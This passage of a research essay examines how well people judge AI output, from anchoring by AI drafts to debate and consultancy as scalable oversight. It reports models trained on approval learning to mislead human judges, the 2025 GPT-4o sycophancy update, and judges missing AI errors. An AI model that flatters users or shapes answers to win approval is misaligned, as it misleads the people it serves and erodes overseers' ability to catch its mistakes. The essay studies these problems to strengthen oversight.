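Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took about three minutes longer, or 22 seconds per suggestion, and accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion on average. That is worthwhile when half the suggestions are flawed, but Tao and colleagues say current models produce far fewer flaws. Suppose one suggestion in ten is flawed and people accept flawed ones at the same rates as in the experiment. Writing reasons for 100 suggestions would then take an extra 37 minutes and prevent people from accepting 2.4 flawed ones, which is about 15 minutes for each. Spending that long could be worthwhile to keep a fictitious reference out of a thesis, but not to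 fix an awkward sentence in an email.

The students' reasons were often shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions because they seemed "worth adding" or because they thought more evidence is always good. Many who rejected the dubious theory did so for the wrong reason. Eighteen said only that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, while 14 mentioned that it might be false. The 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

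It is also unclear whether the requirement helped because students had to explain their decisions, because they spent longer on them, or because they took it as a hint that some suggestions might be wrong. If they had become more suspicious of every suggestion, they would probably have rejected more of the sound ones too, but they didn't. The activity was ungraded, and the researchers did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

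People accept AI text less readily in some settings. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions, so better instructions may have left staff with less to reject. But the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to review.

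### Drafts that pull the judge towards them

The students had already written their proposals before they received the suggestions. People who ask an AI for a first draft have no text of their own to compare it with. Their later judgments may stay close to what they saw first, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for the stories and 83% for the pitches). The AI's drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories began with the narrator waking up. People rarely submitted the drafts unchanged, and their editing made the final texts much more varied. But on most measures these texts were still more alike than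 those written without AI.

The researchers also promised some writers a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among writers who had AI help, those rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's wording and produced more varied pitches. The stories showed a similar pattern, but the difference could have been due to chance. So people can move further from a draft when they have a reason to. But the gain in variety came with slightly lower technical quality, and similar texts are not necessarily worse.

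People also edit less when the AI has written the text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters when an AI had written the abstract than when a person had, but those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that when an assistant used passages people had highlighted, they accepted more of its text and edited it less, but felt less ownership of the result. Both findings are ambiguous, because a good draft needs fewer changes.

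Clearer evidence of anchoring comes from AI summaries in search results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on public debates, some with a one-sided AI summary. People who saw a summary moved towards its view. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, which suggests that learning from the summary may not fully explain the shift. Placement did not affect people's support for policies or what they intended to do.

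People may not notice this influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted other users' reviews more than AI summaries. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as more influential. People who already distrust AI summaries may therefore gain little from another warning that AI can be wrong.

### What a draft leaves out

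All four flaws in Tao's experiment were in the text, where a careful student could find them. To notice an omission, a judge has to think of something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

There is little direct evidence on how often people miss omissions when they review AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions may not have mattered much, since 21 of 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand left out the same items. But this comparison doesn't show whether physicians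 notice omissions when they review a draft.

Experiments with AI reviewers show a clearer difference between judging answers and coming up with them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers. In one test, a leading model beat chance by 28 percentage points at catching answers that didn't belong, but by only 4 points at recovering answers that were missing. People may have the same weakness, but the experiment didn't test them.

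Missing information does not always lead to worse decisions. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a model played a user who read an AI's answer and made a plan. With ordinary answers, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed. When the AI followed stored preferences that could make it leave out important information, the share rose to 23% at most. The model could fill many of the gaps from its own knowledge, but a person new to the subject might not be able to.

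An AI can also leave out whole topics, and there is better evidence about people on this point. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, set to be either positive or critical about social media, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Essays written with the critical assistant contained more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those written with the positive one more about connecting with people around the world. People who wrote alone covered a wider range of topics.

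Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just used such an assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writer may have judged each suggestion fairly, but the essay was no longer the one they had intended. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

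This assistant was designed to favor one side, so ordinary assistants may have a smaller effect. It also used a model based on GPT-3, which is much weaker than current systems.

### Reading suggestions instead of thinking

The suggestions also changed how people wrote. Writers normally think of something to say, put it into words and then judge the result. In Bhat's interviews, people described starting to think and then finding a finished sentence on the screen. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People then considered whether they agreed with the sentence, which took less effort than working out what they thought.

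On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 seconds. If the assistant had been running for the people who wrote alone, suggestions would have appeared during their natural pauses for only 72 seconds. The researchers conclude that people spent at least 37 seconds judging suggestions, which used up much of the time they saved by typing less.

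People tended to write about topics the assistant had suggested, even in sentences they wrote themselves. The odds that they wrote something of their own on a topic were 1.65 times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it. Their own writing may explain part of this link, because the assistant based its suggestions on what they had already written.

*Timing Matters*, an experiment published in 2025, offers better evidence that the order matters. People who used an AI before thinking of their own ideas had ideas more like the AI's than people who thought alone first (p = 0.006). The people who used the AI first also produced slightly fewer ideas, although that difference could be due to chance.

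People who first make their own attempt can compare the AI's version with it, but the AI still influences them. Jo and Raghavan gave all their story writers up to five minutes to plan before the AI became available. The stories written with AI were still more alike on most measures than those written without it.

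## Answers trained to win approval: judging when the proposer adapts to the judge

The jars at the jam stall stayed the same however shoppers judged them. Most products do adapt to buyers, but slowly. Manufacturers make more of what sells, and a maker of air conditioners has little reason to add a second hose if buyers give the one-hose model five stars. AI training adapts much faster, by making a system more likely to give the answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer. So each new answer comes from a system that has already adjusted to its judges, including their mistakes.

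### How looks and quality come apart

If a proposer writes eight report drafts like the earlier ones (mean quality 60, standard deviation 10, r = 0.5) and submits only the one that will look best to the judge, that draft looks 1.42 standard deviations better than average. Its expected quality is therefore 60 + 0.5 × 10 × 1.42, or 67.1.

Four drafts screened in this way all look good to the judge. They differ less in looks than ordinary drafts do, but almost as much in quality, so the judge's accuracy among them is only about 0.33, and picking the best-looking one adds about 3 points instead of 5. The judge still gets a draft worth about 70, compared with 65 from four unscreened drafts. Screening makes judging less accurate but does no harm here, because the drafts that look better are still better on average.

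Training can also produce kinds of answer that were not among the original drafts. Suppose that how good a draft looks is its quality plus its appeal, where appeal is anything that pleases the judge without making the draft better. If quality and appeal are unrelated, the judge's accuracy is

r = q / √(q² + a²)

where q is the spread of quality and a is the spread of appeal. With q at 10, picking the best-looking of four drafts gives:

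| Spread of appeal | Accuracy r | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 67.3 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 64.6 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 62.5 |

As the proposer finds more ways to please, drafts vary more in appeal and the judge's choice depends less on quality. If every draft gains the same amount of appeal, a judge who compares drafts chooses as well as before, but a judge who sees one at a time and accepts whatever looks good enough will accept more bad ones. The proposer may also put effort into appeal that would have gone into quality. Appeal and quality then trade off, as the binding and the entries did for the dictionary publisher, and accuracy can fall below zero.

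*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same problem theoretically and gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the trained system's behaviour.

### Judges before and after approval training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a system's answers before and after the system had this kind of training. On a reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the system's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Participants earned more for correct verdicts, and the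 researchers had already dropped applicants who judged badly or carelessly in a trial round.

The researchers trained two systems for the reading task, one with rewards based on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other with rewards based on the votes of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they imitated human judges by automatically rewarding code that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

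| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers that judges accepted** | | |
| Reading, reward from verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot users' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| **All verdicts that were mistaken** | | |
| Reading, reward from verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot users' votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
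| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the AI was trained to win approval, judges approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect answers they accepted rose by 24.1 points in the first reading experiment, and the share of incorrect programs rose by 18.3 points. If the judges' standards stayed the same, training made wrong answers look about 0.6 standard deviations better in reading and 0.5 in programming.

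In the first reading experiment, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. With two possible answers, r is roughly one minus twice the error rate, so it fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they accepted more of the wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

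The judges' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49), so the judges probably shared some mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more in training than in a single choice because a system can learn to exploit them, whereas mistakes peculiar to one judge tend to cancel out.

### The dispute over the training

These results are from 2024, with small models that are now old, and later work casts doubt on how far they apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading system was usually given only the start of the passage during training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage,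 so it couldn't check whether answers were correct, and the system had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used chatbot users' votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the system did little better than guessing. This suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

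The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They defended the shortened passages by saying that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Both responses appear in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique.

The judges did become less accurate, and nobody has repeated that part of the study with the corrected training. But the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer gave the system and its reward model the information they need. A system that can find the right answer can win approval by giving it, so its answers can become more accurate as well as more convincing, whereas a system that can't find it can only make its answers look better. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval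 creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

Other studies have since found cases where approval and quality diverge. In one test in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with an evaluator's top rating to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs or decisions in ways they might regret. Such conversations were a small share of the total, and according to the study, some people may really want to defer to an AI.

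### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with, flatters or validates people too much.

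According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like the update, and the company's automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

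OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy explicitly, but none of the tests before release measured it. In this case the written rule covered a problem that users' judgments missed, though it had no effect without a test to enforce it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings were good.

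OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of the full release, partly through users' feedback. People could therefore recognise it, but OpenAI had not asked users the right question in the earlier trial. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer, not whether they would want an assistant that always agreed with them. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

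### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Some got replies that supported their actions, and others got replies that didn't.

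People rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same adviser again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Many described the supportive AI as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently took agreement as a sign of good judgment. However, the other replies disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference could be due to people disliking criticism.

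Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with a third expected by chance. These people mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore knew what they were choosing, and an AI company would be wrong to treat their choice as a judgment of how good the advice was.

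More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions:

| Version | Accuracy when a user kept pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
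| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users much of the time. The accuracy figures come from a separate automated test, so people may never have seen the mistakes. They may also have rated the most accurate version lower because of its tone rather than because it disagreed with them. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve emails, and the resulting emails were about equally good across versions.

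Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read AI replies, ranging from critical to gushing, to someone in a conflict. Participants trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive. Both ratings fell when the flattery became obvious. The conflicts were invented, so the flattery may have been easier to notice than flattery aimed at the participants themselves.

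Together, these experiments suggest that people penalise flattery when they recognise it. A system trained on their ratings would therefore tend towards agreement that people enjoy but don't recognise as flattery, which is harder to correct than gushing praise. Current systems can also argue well for whatever they propose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

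### What could make judging accurate again

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike conceded that work designed to mislead is harder to judge. He pointed to Go programs that play better than any human but have simple weaknesses an opponent can exploit. He still thought judging misleading work might be easier than producing it. He expected OpenAI's models to learn to fool human judges at some point, but argued that an imperfect measure can be useful for a while before models learn to exploit it.

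Giving judges more time might help. The passages in Wen's reading task would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the three-minute limit was too short. The researchers took their correct answers from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that people can do the task when they have time to read. But none of these studies varied the time limit for judging the trained system's answers. The programming judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system (558 seconds, against 540) and tested them slightly more, yet made more mistakes.

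More time also helps only if people use it to check something. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group continued to find their AI more helpful than the neutral group found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, which they could not have learned from any single conversation.

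There is less evidence on expert judges. Wen's judges had relevant experience, but the study did not compare them with people who had more or less skill. In a single case, OpenAI's testers were better than its users at sensing that something was wrong, although they couldn't say what.

Checking outcomes has the strongest support. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the systems only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every available test. The systems became more accurate, and the number of bad answers that judges wrongly accepted rose far less than after approval training. On the reading task, the systems' arguments were often unconvincing, so judges more often said they were unsure. On the programming task, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

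This remedy requires a ground truth that the proposer can't influence, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Advice about a quarrel with a friend has neither, and its effects may take months to appear. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes matter and then measure them.

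## Judges with an AI assistant: does help make judging reliable?

Most people who argue that judging is easier expect judges to have help. Leike, for example, placed his hopes in judges with AI help. An AI assistant might discuss an answer with the judge, list the answer's flaws, argue against it or suggest how to check it.

### Critiques and debates

Early results were encouraging. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues had language models write critiques of text summaries, and people who used the critiques found about 50% more flaws. But that figure doesn't measure whether people judged whole summaries more accurately. Christiano had suggested the same division of labour for finding security holes.

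In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues did so in 2024. In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges in both studies were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

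Some of the consultants in Michael's experiments were people, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan's experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, so the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved.

However, the researchers assigned the consultants' answers, and half the time the assigned answer was wrong. Someone who asks an AI system a question normally gets the answer the system itself favours, which is right more often than not. Researchers call this setup open consultancy, and it is harder for a new method to beat than consultancy with assigned answers.

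### Advice from an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra help improves on open consultancy. They told their judges that the AI was usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants guessed first, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. They spent about seven minutes per question. Before the discussion, half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate.

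The second study gave judges more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects, for $17.50 each. They read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. A separate group of ten did the research without AI help.

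| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Their own knowledge | 55% |
| A discussion with the AI | 69% |
| A discussion, plus arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |
| **Second study** | |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Research, plus the AI's answer | 74% |
| Research, plus the AI's answer and suggested questions | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

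Talking to the AI helped people a lot, but the extra help did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study. No group did better than a judge who accepted every AI answer without reading it.

In the first study, each of the 192 participants saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) chose the right answer. The AI had given 20 of the 72 the right answer during the conversation, and 40 had noticed contradictions in what it told them or worked out the answer from its replies to their questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

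The overall score implies that these judges also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. If we treat agreeing with the AI as accepting its answer, their judging accuracy, r, was about 0.20, close to the 0.18 for the students who accepted or rejected writing suggestions without giving reasons.

The arguments for both sides did help in one respect. People who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more often right when it was wrong (p < 0.001), which is when oversight matters most. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the suggested research questions in the second study did not have this benefit.

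Those suggestions may even have lowered scores. Among the first 67 freelancers, people who received them scored 72%, and those who didn't scored 74%, a small but significant difference. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

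The scores of the ten people without AI help varied much more than the rest. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may therefore help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, though ten people are too few to show this.

### Why research increased confidence in wrong answers

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what they already believe. In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong. The $15 bonuses did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if that claim did not settle the question.

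In one question, judges had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, which the AI said meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The AI also explained the opening phrase, "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both. A judge who looks up that phrase and finds the explanation correct learns nothing about which option is better, but may trust the AI more.

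Misleading sources could produce the same pattern. If a question fooled GPT-4 because most web pages give a wrong or incomplete account, an unbiased researcher would also become more confident in the wrong answer. A large group that researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations, but the study had only ten such people.

Confirmation bias may be hard to avoid in practice, because judges often know or can guess what the AI concluded. For example, someone checking whether a system is telling the truth about its own aims may start out expecting that it is, because it has been right about many other things.

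Recchia and colleagues tested only two simple kinds of help, and only on questions with two possible answers. Some participants may not have tried hard, and the models are old. On the other hand, nobody had trained the advisers to convince these judges, and the previous section showed that such training can make wrong answers harder to catch.

### How often the adviser is right

Recchia and colleagues stress that the earlier experiments used consultants who were right half the time, while theirs were right three quarters of the time. This changes what counts as a good result. If an adviser is right in a share p of cases, the judge's accuracy is

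p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

In the first study, the judges accepted about 82% of right answers and rejected 37.5% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same with other advisers, the results would be:

| How often the adviser is right | Accepting every answer | Judging each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% |

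The same judges look useful with the first adviser and harmful with the last. They do better than they would by accepting every answer only if the adviser is right less than about 68% of the time. In reality, people would probably trust a better adviser more, so they would reject fewer of its right answers but also tend to miss more of its mistakes.

Besides overall accuracy, it also matters how many mistakes a judge catches. Someone who accepts every answer from a 90% accurate system is right 90% of the time but catches no mistakes. The judge in the table catches more than a third of them but also rejects many good answers. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer could cause an accident and a rejected right one only needs a second look.

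In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern leading model in which an oversight method had done better than open consultancy.

### Newer debates with human judges

Two more recent experiments also found that debate works better than an adviser assigned to one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultation with such an adviser. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between them.

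In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The study had 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

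Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who consulted a single adviser. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have improved somewhat without the debate. The groups finished only 9 points apart, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Pooling the votes of several people who had read the debate, and giving confident voters more weight, produced the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

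Judges also had some idea of when they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of all judgments made after reading the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. In the health-plan experiments, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. The single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate.

Replacing the human judges with AI models would not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

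Carro and colleagues assigned the single adviser a true or false answer to defend, and had no group in which the adviser could choose its answer. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate beats open consultancy with a current model.

### What people add to a better AI

Recchia's result fits a broader pattern. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues, the analysis found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Working together lowered performance on tasks that required a decision and raised it on tasks that involved creating content.

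Judging an AI's answer is a decision task, so this is discouraging for oversight. But people working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two alone even when the AI helps them. In Recchia's first study, people went from 55% to 71% with the AI, which would still count as a loss because the AI alone scored 75%.

The review also found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Overseers will increasingly be in the second situation.

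Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported a more hopeful result in 2022, when people chatting with an AI answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If they are right about how participants answered, the advantage of working together came from knowledge the AI lacked, and it should shrink as models learn more.

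More recent experiments have tested directly whether people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of them correctly, while individual people answered 43.5% correctly. The AI was wrong and the people's majority answer right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing correctly between the two answers would raise accuracy by at most about 9 points over the AI alone.

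On the questions where the AI was least certain, people got 28.4% right unaided and 38.3% right when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations. The AI alone got 37.7% right. About two thirds of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's suggestions on questions it had got right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on the questions the AI got wrong. Dividing questions into parts helped people with reading and fact-finding but made no difference to how well they detected deception.

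*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. With AI help, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would think its reviewers had improved and miss that they had become a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors.

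How much AI assistance helps raters can also change as they gain experience. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters got better at the task and the assistance no longer helped them.

### Help that shows the evidence

AI help worked better in a study of court files. If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the company without a trial, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that the court should have refused 4% of 188 approved cases because of serious defects.

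The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the company sued within the time limit. For each one, it gives a recommendation and quotes the supporting passages, which the reviewer can see highlighted in the original file. They trained 66 law students for the task and gave them up to ten minutes per case, with or without the assistant.

Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and students who had it were 26% faster. The assistant alone scored about 93%. Assisted students did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not significant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

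This task differs from Recchia's in ways that could explain the better result. The case files contained the evidence, and students could check a quoted payment date in seconds instead of searching through about 55 pages. In Recchia's second study, the suggested questions showed people what to look for, but they still had to find and interpret it themselves. The students also didn't have to decide what a sound case requires, because lawyers and court staff had specified that beforehand. As with the health-plan calculators, the help removed tedious work, and here the remaining judgment was fairly easy.

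### Asking less of the judge

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can confidently rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. The method picks a specialist at random and asks only whether their answer is the correct one. If the specialist says no, that answer is ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer. The AI's accuracy is then estimated by

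(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out diagnosis in a third of its mistakes, or 10% of all cases. So if an AI avoids the ruled-out diagnosis 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

However, each judgment carries less information, so in this example the method needs about 3.9 times as many judgments as it would if experts could give the correct diagnosis. A one-point error in q also changes the estimate by three points. Because the method estimates the AI's accuracy over many questions, a doctor can't use it to check whether today's diagnosis is right. It also requires a complete list of possible answers, which doesn't exist for a research plan or an essay.

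Another approach is to send people only some of the AI's work and include their mistakes in the calculation. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for AI systems that audit medical records. The system states how confident it is in each answer. An organisation accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The share of cases that end up correct is

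c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the reviewers' success rate on the others.

On their own, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to meet a 76% accuracy target with a margin for statistical error, the clinicians would have to review 29.6% of Sonnet's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet's cases needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

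An organisation can measure h, its reviewers' success rate, but Chatrath and colleagues had no reviewers' results for these cases and assumed a rate of 90%. They therefore also calculated the lowest rate at which each system would still meet the target. Among the systems that met it at 90%, this minimum ranged from 66% to 89%, so some would miss the target if reviewers did only slightly worse than assumed.

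The assumption matters because reviewers get the cases the AI finds hardest. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people were right on such questions only 38% of the time, even with help. They were online workers facing a mixture of very difficult questions, and clinicians reading patient records may do far better. But a success rate measured on ordinary cases could still overstate how often clinicians are right on the cases they review.

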